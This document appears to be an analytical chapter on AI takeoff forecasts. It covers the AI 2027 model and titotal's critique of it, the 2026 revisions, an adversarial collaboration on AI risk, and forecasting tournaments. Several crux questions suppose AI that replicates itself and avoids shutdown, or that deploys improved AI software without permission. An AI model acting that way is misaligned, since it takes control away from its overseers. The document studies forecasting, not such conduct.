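| AI speeds up research greatly before it can do all the coding | Unsupported: two guesses and a curve between them | Measured speed-ups fall behind the curve | About two years later |
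| Computing power and research staff keep growing at recent rates | Qualified: past growth | Investment, hiring or chip supply slows | About one year later |
| Labour alone can represent the inputs to software research | Unstated | Researchers wait for chips to run experiments | About one year later |
| After that, each doubling of the research speed-up takes about two-thirds as long as the last | Unsupported: worked back from another guess | Progress is fast but steady | Takeoff this fast becomes less likely, 38% instead of 50% |
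| AI that surpasses human AI researchers soon surpasses experts in other fields | Qualified: plausible but untested | AI transforms AI research and little else | Superintelligence later, coder on time |

The range in the third row shows why it is risky to examine premises one at a time. Two of the forecasters put the necessary time horizon at about six weeks and ten years, a difference of a little over six doublings. If every doubling takes 4.5 months, their disagreement shifts the forecast by 28 months. If the time horizon starts at 15 minutes and each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, the shift is less than eight months. Someone who accepts the second premise therefore needs a less precise estimate for the third.

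The table omits another premise, that nobody deliberately slows AI down, because it affects the forecast's meaning more than its timing. In August 2026 Lifland and colleagues clarified that their forecasts assume this. They had not been clear about it before, and some of them had been assuming it while others had barely considered it. Listing their assumptions at their first meeting could have revealed this difference.

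The table benefits from hindsight. Someone filling it in during April 2025 could have written most of the first column but few of the numbers in the last column, and might have missed the sixth row.

### What titotal found in the equations

In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes as titotal published a long critique of the timelines model and its code, aimed mainly at the second premise. Lifland's forecast gave a 45% weight to the version of the model with accelerating growth, in which the first doubling of the time horizon takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. These times exclude any extra speed-up from AI research assistance.

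As in the models of self-improvement, infinitely many doublings then fit into a finite time. It equals the first doubling time divided by 1 − *d*, where *d* is the factor of 0.9, which gives 45 months. Starting from 15 minutes:

- after 10 doublings and 29 months, the time horizon is about six weeks of work
- after 20 doublings and 39 months, it is about 130 years of work
- five and a half months later, it is infinite.

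The formula does not include the starting time horizon. When one reader changed it in the code from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the most likely arrival date for the superhuman coder was still 2026, though the median moved to 2035. Lowering the factor *d* from 0.95 to 0.8 cuts the time until the curve becomes infinite from 90 months to 22.5, but the original code fixed *d* at 0.9, with no range of uncertainty.

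The historical data could not settle which curve to use either. titotal fitted two accelerating curves to METR's measurements, each with three adjustable numbers, and found the fits almost indistinguishable. One curve gave an infinite time horizon by 2030, while the other gave a time horizon of a few months.

titotal also ran the model backwards. Since it predicts how much AI will speed up research in future, the same equations should give sensible values for the past. Instead they gave speed-ups below 1, as if AI had been slowing researchers down in 2022. The cause was a mistake in the code. The forecasters thought AI was making research about 1.1 times as fast in 2025 and that a superhuman coder would make it 8.5 times as fast. Halfway between the two, the code used the geometric mean, the square root of 1.1 × 8.5, which is 3.06. Lifland had intended to do this only with the part above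 1, which gives the square root of 0.1 × 7.5, or 0.87, and a speed-up of 1.87. The published model therefore assumed that AI would help far more, far sooner, than he believed.

The forecast's presentation also had problems. A widely shared graph of the forecast did not come from the model. The write-up of the second, more complicated model showed a curve fitted to benchmark scores, but the simulation used dates that the forecasters chose by judgement.

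### What the forecasters conceded and what they kept

The forecasters paid titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, $500 each. According to their *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*, published in late 2025, correcting the speed-up mistake alone delayed the median arrival date of a superhuman coder by nine months. All the fixes together, including a few the forecasters added themselves, moved the median from August 2027 to November 2029 and cut the chance of one arriving by the end of 2027 from about 55% to 30%. They apologised for the graph, which also contained an error, and edited the write-up to explain where they had used judgement. They agreed that the benchmark curve had served little purpose and dropped it from their next model.

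They still defended accelerating growth, and now thought that its 45% weight had been too low. Their main argument is that METR measures tasks by how long they take people, so an AI that can do everything people can do has an infinite time horizon. If AI reaches that level with a finite amount of computing power and software progress, the time horizon must at some point grow faster than exponentially. They add that a four-month project depends much more on planning and noticing mistakes than a four-hour one does, and that these skills carry over from one long task to another.

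The definitional argument is fairly good, but it does not show when the acceleration starts. Growth could stay close to exponential until just before the end, and a forecast for the next three years depends on whether it does. Lifland tried to check his intuitions by estimating how hard successive doublings would be, without looking at what his answers meant for the model. His estimates implied that the curve was too aggressive at short time horizons. The team kept the curve anyway because they found nothing better that was equally simple.

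The forecasters respond to the nanosecond test by saying that nobody should change the starting horizon alone. If doublings get easier as AI improves, then a much weaker AI should also have a much slower first doubling. Going from 15 minutes down to 15 nanoseconds removes about 36 doublings, so by this rule the first doubling would take roughly 16 years and the horizon would take more than 160 years to reach infinity. That result is sensible, but it also shows that the model had an unstated premise connecting these two inputs, which users of the code could violate without noticing.

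titotal's broader complaint was that people should not base life decisions on a model with so little behind it. The *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines* answers that "the alternative to modeling is vibes", and that anyone deciding whether to start law school already relies on some view of when advanced AI will arrive. This is true, but the decision needs only a rough probability. A precise-looking median can make people more confident than the rough probability would, and in this case the median moved by more than two years once two outsiders had examined the work.

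### Did new data or a changed assumption move the forecast?

The forecasters have since revised their work several times. The rows use different milestones, so their dates are not comparable.

| Revision | Change in the median | Main cause |
|---|---|---|
| Corrections, 2025 | Superhuman coder: August 2027 to November 2029 | Errors and assumptions |
| New model, December 2025 | Superhuman coder: January 2027 to December 2031 | Mostly assumptions |
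| First quarter, April 2026 | Full coding automation: late 2029 to mid-2028 (Kokotajlo), early 2032 to mid-2030 (Lifland) | Mostly new data |
| "Q2.5", August 2026 | Slightly earlier | New method and new data |
| "Q3.5", November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher: from about the end of 2028 (Kokotajlo) to 2027 | New data |

The largest shift came in December 2025. The AI Futures Project puts it at three to five years and attributes it mainly to better modelling. The five-year figure compares the new model with the accelerating version of the old one, using median values for every input. Two of the five years came from expecting less help from AI before it can do all the coding. Slower growth in computing power and staff added a year, and so did counting the computing power that experiments need. The remaining year came from updated parameters, more than half of it because time horizons had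 grown more slowly than expected. So assumptions account for about four of the five years, and new data for perhaps half a year.

In April 2026, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* moved the medians about a year and a half earlier. METR had published a new version of its time-horizon measure, and recent models were continuing its fast trend. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his to 4.5. Kokotajlo had also thought full coding automation would need a time horizon of three years, but he lowered this to one year because a new Anthropic model had impressed him. This changed the third premise in the table, which already had little support. It is hard to say whether the new threshold is an improvement or a reaction to one good model.

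By August the forecasters wanted to rely less on the second and third premises, which Lifland and colleagues called huge weaknesses of the time-horizon method. They gave most weight instead to how much AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. Kokotajlo, for example, thought that programmers were working at twice their unaided speed, that the gain over unaided speed was doubling every five months, and that full automation would correspond to 20 times unaided speed. By his estimates, the gain must grow from 1 to 19, which takes just over four doublings and puts full automation in spring 2028.

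This replaces an arbitrary threshold with one that is easier to interpret, but the weak point is then the estimate of the current speed-up. Kokotajlo treated 1.04, the low end of a METR study, as roughly a lower bound. Starting from there, the same calculation gives spring 2030. He was somewhat reassured that this method, time horizons and company revenue all gave about the same date. However, he had chosen the parameters for all three, and the team acknowledged that they might have been unconsciously biased towards their existing views.

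The same update also changed the takeoff part of the model. In the earlier version, AI benefited from new software immediately, with no delay for retraining a model. Adding that delay made very fast takeoffs less likely. Someone who trains models for a living might spot this sort of omission in a list of premises.

In November, METR's report on Anthropic brought the forecast dates forward again. Lifland and colleagues used several quick methods to make new estimates. A straight-line extension of recent progress in research taste gives a superhuman AI researcher in July or September 2027, and an extension of staff-reported speed-ups gives mid-2028. Using only the runs of their old model that matched the acceleration METR had found gives February 2027.

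New data clearly caused this revision, but it also showed that something in the model was wrong, since the model gave such an acceleration a very low probability. The forecasters looked for the faulty premise and reached no firm conclusion. This weakens the case for the February date. The surviving runs are a small fraction of the model's runs, and they may have matched the observation for reasons unrelated to what happened at Anthropic.

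Nearly every correction in 2025 moved the forecast later, but the next surprise pointed to an earlier takeoff. In a premortem that covered only why takeoff had not arrived, analysts would have missed the more useful question for August 2026 of why it might be arriving early.

Critics are also attacking other premises in the table. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the forecasts with internal data from OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the original scenario's task lengths are 111 times those OpenAI reports for its own work and 114 times Google's. That gap is almost seven doublings, or two and a half years at 4.5 months each, which suggests that the first premise may be wrong. The November forecast depends less on that premise than the original did.

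Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, challenges the last premise. People who expect a long wait usually argue that AI will need data from outside AI research before it can surpass experts in other fields. Tadepalli argues that METR's findings should not change their minds, because METR studied only the automation of AI research. Tadepalli also suspects that more computing power for experiments drove much of the acceleration, which would make the sixth premise matter again. Mowshowitz accepts the direction of the November revision but thinks a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is somewhat less likely than not.

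### A forecast with no code to inspect

Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of Open Philanthropy, published a very different sort of forecast in 2021, and a group of volunteers later red-teamed it to find its weaknesses. Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI, which would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did, at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100. He drew on a survey of AI researchers and several technical reports, and used his judgement to combine them. A reviewer can examine only the sources and how Karnofsky weighed them, because there is no simulation to run.

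A key-assumptions check suits this kind of forecast well. Karnofsky's summary of the survey gave about 70% by 2100, and Cotra's report comparing AI with the human brain gave about 80%. Davidson's report, based on how often ambitious research programmes succeed, gave about 20%. The plain average is 57%, and leaving out Davidson raises it to 75%. Karnofsky's estimate of two-thirds therefore depends on an unstated premise about how much weight to give Davidson's method. Cotra and Davidson also worked for the same organisation, Open Philanthropy, so their reports are not fully independent. A reader can find both points in an hour without any mathematics.

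### What a list can catch

A list of premises would have caught a good deal in AI 2027. Asking what researchers need besides labour would have brought up chips for their experiments, and listing growth in investment as a premise would have raised the question of whether it could continue. Those two premises account for two of the five years in the December revision, while the mistake in the code accounts for nine months. A list would also have revealed the confusion about what 2027 meant.

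It helps if someone other than the forecasters lists the assumptions. The AI Futures Project says its team did not realise that its old model implicitly assumed software improvements do not get harder to find. Economists who study innovation would have asked about this immediately, because their standard equation has a term for it. The check can uncover unstated premises only if someone taking part is able to notice them. titotal also really disagreed, an advantage that an appointed devil's advocate lacks.

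An analyst can doubt a premise without understanding how it affects the forecast. *The practical value of flawed models* reports that its writer found accelerating growth dubious and set its probability to about zero in the code, but missed how strange the curve was until titotal's critique appeared. A checklist would have correctly marked the premise "unsupported", but would not have revealed that the curve reached infinity on the same date whatever its starting point.

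No question about beliefs could have found the interpolation mistake, because Lifland's belief was reasonable and the code did something else. A reviewer could find it without reading every line of code, because running the model backwards showed that something was wrong and trying an absurd starting value exposed the oddity in the curve. Both tests take an afternoon if the code is public. The forecasters admit that, before publishing, they had not tested how the time-horizon curve behaved in the past.

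For a forecast that comes from a simulation, the check therefore needs another column to record what happens when someone switches each premise off, sets it to an extreme value, or projects it into the past. Lifland used a cruder method to allow for undiscovered errors. In April 2025, the later of his model's medians was December 2028, and he set his own at 2030 to account for unknown mistakes. That adjustment looked wise by the end of the year, but it looks less so after METR's report, because a model can have errors in both directions and anyone adjusting for unknown ones has to guess which are larger.

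## Do structured debates bring people who disagree about AI closer together?

titotal's critique changed the AI 2027 forecast partly because it exposed a mistake in the code. Most disagreements about AI contain no such mistake for one side to point out. In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree agree on questions and methods meant to test their disagreement, usually with a neutral moderator. The most thorough one on AI lasted eight weeks and hardly changed anyone's mind. Its subject was whether AI will cause a catastrophe, not how fast takeoff will be, although the speed of AI progress turned out to be part of what divided the participants.

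### Eight weeks of argument

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes a project that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in April and May 2023. The institute recruited 11 "sceptics", who had put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in its earlier Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Nine of them were superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting world events. The 11 "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject well. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, recommended many of them.

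Each participant estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning that humanity dies out or collapses for at least a million years. They argued on an online forum, and every two weeks each had a call with someone from the other group. On these calls they summarised each other's views and looked for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change their minds. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

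| Chance of AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics, median | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Sceptics, mean | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Concerned, median | 25% | 20% |
| Concerned, mean | 28.4% | 23.8% |

The two groups' median forecasts moved slightly closer together, but the sceptics' mean fell, so it is unclear whether the sceptics as a group moved towards the concerned group. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them. Three of the six said they did so because governments and the public were taking AI risk more seriously after the release of GPT-4, a change they could have noticed without the project.

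In a survey at the end, each group's summary of the other's best arguments closely matched what the other group had written, so simple misunderstanding doesn't explain the result. Some participants still complained that the other side misunderstood them, though, and it is possible to summarise an argument without appreciating how strong it is.

The two groups agreed on more than their forecasts of catastrophe suggest. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. But when the institute asked when AI would displace humans as the main force determining what happens in the world, the median sceptic answered 2450 and the median concerned participant answered 2045. They therefore disagreed mostly about what happens after AI reaches human level, which is close to the dispute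 over takeoff. The sceptics expected a long tail of important tasks that AI still could not do, slow progress in robotics, and decisions not to deploy powerful systems.

The median sceptic gave a 30% chance that AI would cause human extinction, halve the population or make life miserable within the next thousand years, and the median concerned participant gave 40%. Concerned participants put most of that risk before 2100, while sceptics spread it over the centuries.

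### How to calculate what a crux is worth

The participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes. They turned the best into forecasting questions, nearly all of which will have an answer by 2030. For each question, participants estimated how likely the event was and how likely they would consider a catastrophe if the event happened.

Rosenberg and colleagues measure the value of a question to one person by how much knowing the answer would improve that person's forecast on average. They illustrate this with an imaginary participant, Alice, who puts the chance of catastrophe at 20%. She thinks there is a 35% chance that AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030, and in that case she would raise her forecast to 28%. The calculation has four steps:

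1. Find her forecast if the event does not happen. Her two possible forecasts must average to her present 20%, so this one is (20 − 0.35 × 28) ÷ 0.65, or 15.7%.
2. Work out how much each change is worth. If her forecast goes from *p* to *q*, the expected gain in her score is *q* log(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *q*) log((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*)). With base-10 logarithms, going from 20% to 28% gains 0.0080 and going from 20% to 15.7% gains 0.0027.
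3. Weight the gains by how likely each outcome is: 0.35 × 0.0080 + 0.65 × 0.0027 = 0.0045.
4. Compare this with the value of learning for certain whether the catastrophe will happen, which is 0.217 for her. The crux is worth about 2% of that.

A score of 2% was good for this project. Among questions resolving by 2030, the concerned group's best scored 2.4% for its median member, and the sceptics' best scored 1.2%.

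The researchers assessed whether a question would bring two people closer together by comparing how far apart the pair would be after each possible answer. Their worked example uses two real participants under false names, Blake (a sceptic) and Yael (concerned). The question is whether METR or a similar group will conclude by the end of 2030 that AI can replicate itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown.

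| | Blake | Yael | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, present forecast | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| Chance that evaluators find these abilities | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Catastrophe, if they do | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| Catastrophe, if they do not | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

The researchers combined the two probabilities of the event by taking the geometric mean of the odds, which gives 22%. The expected gap is then 0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2, or about 21.7 points, one point less than the current gap. Rosenberg and colleagues report a gap of 21.5 points and a reduction of 5.35%, probably because they measured disagreement on a logarithmic scale.

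That question was the strongest convergent crux the project found. Counting its two slightly different versions together, it was the best available question for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a sceptic and a concerned participant. If the evaluators find these abilities, Blake and Yael will be further apart than before. The gap shrinks on average only because the evaluators are more likely to find nothing, which would make Yael less worried.

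### Why one question rarely closes a large gap

If someone's probabilities are coherent, their present forecast must equal the average of the forecasts they might later hold, weighted by how likely they think each one is. They therefore cannot expect to move in a particular direction on average. A sceptic whose forecast is 0.1% can give at most a one-in-ten chance that it will ever reach 1%.

This also limits how much closer a crux can bring two people. It can shrink their expected gap in percentage points only if they disagree about how likely the event is, because the forecasts each person would make if it did or didn't happen must average to their current forecast. To close most of a large gap, they must also agree on what the event would mean.

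Rosenberg and colleagues describe an imaginary pair who meet both conditions. One puts the chance of extinction at 1% and the other at 40%, but both would say 90% if AI caused explosive economic growth by 2030, and under 1% if it did not. They disagree only about how likely that growth is (1% against 44%), so waiting until 2030 would remove 99% of their disagreement. For the median pair of real participants, none of the questions came close to removing that much.

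Several questions concerned the speed of AI progress, and the table compares them with the question about self-replication. The last column gives the expected effect on the median pair of a sceptic and a concerned participant.

| Event, by 2030 unless stated | Concerned | Sceptics | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can replicate, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 25% | 1% | 5.4% smaller |
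| AI, unasked, writes software that is better at writing AI, and deploys it without permission | 10% | 2% | 1.6% smaller |
| The computing power needed for top performance in a major field of AI falls 100-fold within a month | 15% | 2% | 1.4% smaller |
| US economy grows by 4% a year on average from 2023 | 25% | 10% | 0.1% smaller |
| AI reliably writes over 10,000 lines of code without bugs | 65% | 70% | 1.0% larger |
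| AI solves the Collatz conjecture or an open Hilbert or Millennium problem | 10% | 20% | 1.6% larger |
| World output grows by more than 15% in one year, by 2070 | 43% | 2% | 5.3% larger |

The coding question could not have brought the groups together because they gave it nearly the same probability. They gave explosive growth very different probabilities, but they also disagreed about what it would mean. Ten of the 22 participants thought it would make catastrophe more likely, and eight thought it would make catastrophe less likely, for example because such an economy would suggest that people have AI under control.

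AI met the condition in the mathematics question in November 2026, when it proved the Riemann hypothesis. The sceptics had thought this twice as likely as the concerned had. By both groups' own forecasts, it should change their views little. The concerned group's median was 20% if it happened and about 24% if it did not, and the sceptics' was 0.12% and 0.10%. Some participants may have reacted more strongly than they predicted in 2023, as Patel has to such proofs, and the institute could easily ask them.

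### Better questions from interviews

The institute's *Conditional Trees* (2024) tested another way of finding cruxes. A conditional tree starts with one event, such as a finding by evaluators, and has a branch for each outcome. Each branch leads to the question that would be most informative in that case. Researchers interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters and wrote 75 questions based on their answers. Eight superforecasters then estimated the risk of extinction given different answers to them. On average, the interview-based questions that resolve by 2030 were nine times as informative as popular AI questions from two forecasting websites.

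A ninefold increase is a large improvement over questions not designed for this purpose, but the result can still be small because the starting number was very small. Only eight people gave the forecasts, and nobody can yet check whether they would change their minds as they said.

Trees do address one weakness of the adversarial collaboration, in which participants were never asked what they would think if several surprising events happened together. If ten independent questions each closed 5% of the remaining gap, together they would close about 40% of the original gap. The total would probably be lower because real cruxes overlap. For example, AI that can replicate itself is also more likely to be able to write better AI.

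### A bet on a mathematics medal

Yudkowsky and Christiano argued about takeoff itself in a series of written conversations in late 2021. Christiano expected AI to improve along fairly smooth trends and pressed Yudkowsky to find predictions about the next few years that they disagreed on. Such predictions were hard to find because Yudkowsky's view was mostly about a later jump and implied little about the years before it.

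Yudkowsky and Christiano eventually settled on forecasting AI performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary school students. Yudkowsky gave at least a 16% chance that an AI could win a gold medal by the end of 2025, and Christiano gave less than 8%. Christiano also gave less than a 4% chance that AI would solve the contest's hardest problem.

In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each reached the gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by solving five of the six problems. Yudkowsky's forecast about the medal was therefore better than Christiano's. Neither system solved the hardest problem, which Christiano had thought even less likely than a gold medal.

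Yudkowsky had given the medal a 16% chance and Christiano 8%. If those probabilities follow from their views of AI, the medal was twice as likely on Yudkowsky's view, and a reader who had thought the two views equally credible should now give Yudkowsky's 67%. Without a medal, that figure would have dropped only to 48%, because both men had thought a medal unlikely. Even 67% is too high, because the medal shows that AI became good at mathematics sooner than Christiano expected but not that it improved in a jump, and Google DeepMind's systems had already reached a silver-medal score the year before.

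Christiano has since become much more worried about a fast takeoff, as his November interview with Patel showed, but one olympiad can explain only a little of that change.

### AI 2027 and "AI as Normal Technology"

Two weeks after *AI 2027* came out in April 2025, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published "AI as Normal Technology". They argued that AI would change the world over decades, as electricity did, because organisations adopt new technology slowly and can learn much of what they need to know only by using it. Readers often treated the two publications as opposites.

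That November, both sets of authors wrote an article together for the magazine *Asterisk* about what they had in common. They agreed that AI short of "strong AGI", roughly AI that can do human cognitive work in general, would be a normal technology, but that strong AGI would not be if companies deployed it in the near future. They expected AI to reach top scores on most existing benchmarks soon, while perhaps still failing at everyday tasks. They also agreed that a secret intelligence explosion would be bad and that governments should watch for one.

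They still disagreed about how soon strong AGI was likely to arrive, but events can resolve that disagreement because they expected similar things of a world with strong AGI. By contrast, the institute's sceptics and concerned participants agreed that powerful AI was coming this century but disagreed about what it would do.

The article was a search for common ground and did not list cruxes with probabilities, so it is hard to tell whether either side changed its views or whether they had always agreed on these points and readers had not noticed.

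### Kokotajlo and Erdil

Patel expected a debate when Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil met on his podcast in November 2026, but found that they agreed on much more than he had thought. He describes their main disagreement as the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI more competent than any human expert. Kokotajlo puts it above 50% and Erdil at around 20%. (Erdil's own figure of 10–20% covers the next three years, a slightly different period.)

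Erdil traces the difference to the software feedback loop, and thinks the evidence is too weak to be confident that the loop would continue through many tenfold improvements. Kokotajlo thinks companies will probably fully automate AI research in 2027, and expects progress to speed up a lot after that. He thinks today's limitations, such as needing far more data than people do, would soon disappear.

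Their disagreement is small compared with the one between the institute's two groups. Going from 20% to 50% takes evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4, while going from the median sceptic's final 0.12% to the concerned group's 20% takes about 200. They also have a good crux that will resolve soon: whether companies fully automate AI research by the end of 2027. This table applies the institute's method to that crux. The first row and Kokotajlo's 52% are based on what they said, and the other numbers are the author's illustration.

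| | Kokotajlo | Erdil | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explosion before 2029 | 55% | 20% | 35 points |
| Full automation of AI research by the end of 2027 | 52% | 10% | |
| Explosion, if it happens | 85% | 60% | 25 points |
| Explosion, if it does not | 22.5% | 15.6% | 7 points |

The combined probability of full automation is 26%, so the expected gap is about 12 points. One question would therefore close about two-thirds of the gap, compared with about 5% for the best question in the institute's project. Part of the improvement comes from the deadline, because if companies have not automated AI research by the end of 2027, only a year is left for an explosion before 2029. The two men could still disagree just as much about the 2030s.

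Kokotajlo's and Erdil's predictions for 2027 will be easier to check than most forecasts about takeoff. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence, while Erdil expects AI that can beat any video game on the Steam store and control robots that fold laundry at about human speed. If Erdil's predictions come true and superintelligence does not arrive, that would count more against Kokotajlo's view than Erdil's.

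### Why people moved so little

Different starting points explain much of the disagreement. The concerned participants often began from what happened to other large mammals when humans arrived, and the sceptics from how slowly the world usually changes. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.12%, then sees evidence that is three times as likely if catastrophe is coming than if it isn't, should move to only about 0.36%. Eight weeks of discussion produced few new facts about AI, so small changes in forecasts may have been reasonable. Recruitment made large changes even less likely, because the institute chose sceptics who had already spent months arguing about these risks in the tournament and still gave a forecast below 1%.

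The groups also disagreed about how far to trust arguments with several steps. Many sceptics thought extinction unlikely because a long series of things would have to go wrong. A concerned participant, whom the report calls Teshi, pointed out that the concerned group thinks survival unlikely because many things would have to go right. Both sides are multiplying probabilities, but they disagree about which outcome depends on many conditions. Commenters on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary suggested another explanation, that anyone who predicts a break with history has to explain why it will happen, while a sceptic can point to the past. One of them replied that this does not make long arguments about the future any more reliable, and that failing to persuade people with good forecasting records is a strong sign that the argument is too weak. That is a fair objection to very high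 confidence, but a weaker one to a forecast of a few per cent, because those records come mostly from questions that resolved within two years.

The evidence for social loyalties is suggestive. For each group, the most informative question resolving by 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The concerned would react strongly if well-known alignment researchers halved their estimates of the risk, but the median sceptic would not react at all, and this question would widen the median pair's disagreement by 10%. Rosenberg and colleagues think that participants were mostly treating their peers' opinions as a sign of new evidence. This is plausible, but people deferring to their friends would have given the same answers, and the project could not tell the two apart.

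Poor questions are a better explanation for why the cruxes looked weak than for why the arguments failed. Participants answered most questions in about ten minutes. One of the questions they later reconsidered for an hour was whether AI would cause two escalating disasters by 2030. The concerned group's median forecast of catastrophe if this happened was 37% after ten minutes and 17% after an hour, so the same event went from raising the group's concern to slightly lowering it. Some questions were also worded unclearly. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's post on the forum LessWrong noted that one version of the self-replication test would be far harder to meet than the other criteria, because running a frontier model on its specialised hardware would take a team of human engineers.

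Participants' predictions about themselves were not very reliable either. Concerned participants often said new AI policies would not change their forecasts much, but several then lowered their forecasts during the project because policymakers had started to take notice. Events also seem to move takeoff forecasters more than debate does, judging by the AI Futures Project's 2026 revisions.

### What they gained without agreeing

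Scientists who have taken part in adversarial collaborations describe a similar pattern. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports a survey in which about 34% said that someone's beliefs had shifted, 24% said that nobody's had, and 41% said it was complicated. Some in the last group said they had learned when their own theory held and when their opponent's did. Scientists can learn this by running an experiment together, but people arguing about the world in 2100 cannot.

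The institute's participants did learn which questions were not worth arguing about. Six had no value for the median member of either group, including whether AI would lift US growth to 4% a year and whether the government would require companies to test AI before release, though journalists and researchers often argue about both. The project also produced dated forecasts that will show in 2030 which group predicted AI better in the short term, but it is unclear how much that would indicate about the rest of the century.

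People can also agree on what to do while disagreeing widely about probabilities. One participant saw no reason for policy to differ between a 1% and a 25% chance that AI kills 60% of humanity, because both were far too high. Kokotajlo and Erdil agreed that the world needs a workable plan for superintelligence on either man's probability estimate, and that the United States should stop antagonising China if it may later need a treaty. They disagreed about whether to pause AI development now, which Erdil thinks would be too early.

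## Do forecasting tournaments and averaged probabilities do better?

A forecasting tournament doesn't require people to persuade each other, as the adversarial collaboration did. People give probabilities for events that could happen soon, the organisers average the answers, and everyone gets a score once the outcome is known. This approach has better experimental support than the competing-hypotheses matrix for questions about world politics, but the same kinds of forecasters have mostly underestimated AI progress.

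### A tournament for US intelligence

From 2011 to 2015, IARPA paid five university teams to compete at predicting events that intelligence analysts follow, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012. It ranked them by Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the probabilities and what happened, so lower scores are better. On a yes-or-no question, someone who gives an event 90% scores 0.02 if it happens and 1.62 if it does not, while someone who answers 50% scores 0.5 either way.

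The Good Judgment Project won the tournament with volunteers from around the world, and ran experiments on them while it competed. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes these experiments. The researchers randomly chose some volunteers to take a 45-minute course in probability, which taught them to ask how often similar events happen, average several estimates and watch for overconfidence. They also had some people work alone and others in teams that shared information and criticised each other's reasoning. After the first year, they put the top 2% of forecasters, whom they called superforecasters, into elite teams. The table gives average Brier scores from the second year for questions that stayed open for at least a month.

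| Forecasters | First week | Last week |
|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 0.46 | 0.26 |
| Alone, trained | 0.42 | 0.24 |
| In teams, untrained | 0.38 | 0.16 |
| In teams, trained | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.07 |

Most questions had two possible answers, and in the first week untrained people working alone did only slightly better than if they had answered 50% every time. They did much better in the last week, presumably because the news had nearly settled many questions by then. Superforecasters were about as accurate in the first week as those people were in the last. They also worked much harder, making 7.8 forecasts per question, compared with 1.6 for members of regular teams.

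*Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) estimates that recruiting better forecasters, training them and having them work together each improved accuracy by roughly 10%. Another 35% came from replacing the plain average with an algorithm that gave some forecasters more weight, favoured recent forecasts and then moved the result further from 50%. That last step makes sense when forecasters have different information. If ten people each say 70% for different reasons, someone who knew all ten reasons would be more confident than any of them. Doubling the logarithm of the odds, for example, turns 70% into 84%. The project's best combined forecasts beat the simple average of untrained people working alone by 60%.

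The effects of training and teams are now in dispute. *Rethinking the Role of Teams and Training in Geopolitical Forecasting*, a reanalysis of the same data, found that these effects shrank, vanished or in some cases reversed after controlling for other variables. Mellers and colleagues had already checked whether trained people and teams scored better only because they forecast later or more often, and the effects remained. Both papers concern individual skill, so the dispute leaves the gain from combining forecasts largely unaffected.

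The tournament showed that people can predict politics some months ahead. Its questions stayed open for 102 days on average, and none for longer than 418. Even over those periods, sensible forecasting habits can fail when something unexpected happens. One question asked whether government forces would be involved in a lethal confrontation in the South or East China Sea before 2012. The best forecasters started at about 20%, the usual rate for such events, and lowered their estimates as quiet weeks went by. In December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams scored worse on this question (1.44) than untrained people working alone (1.31).

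### Four surprises about AI

The Forecasting Research Institute applied these methods to much longer horizons in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. According to Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts refined their forecasts through four stages of discussion and could win prizes for good written explanations. The median superforecaster put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI expert at 3%.

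No one can score those forecasts yet, but 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had been resolved by mid-2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the AI results that later occurred. The MATH benchmark contains competition problems, MMLU contains exam questions in many subjects, and QuALITY contains questions about long texts.

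| What happened | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| AI's score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| AI's score on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| **Average** | **9.7%** | **24.6%** |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. Yudkowsky's 16% for the olympiad medal was better than either group's figure. Multiplying the likelihood ratios for the four results favours the experts' view of AI by about 65 to 1, but the true ratio is much smaller because multiplying assumes the results are independent, and all four depend on how fast language models improved.

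Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate. Both were too optimistic about climate technology. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median expert expected $3.50. The actual cost was $7.50. So the AI results do not support a general rule that forecasters should expect faster change.

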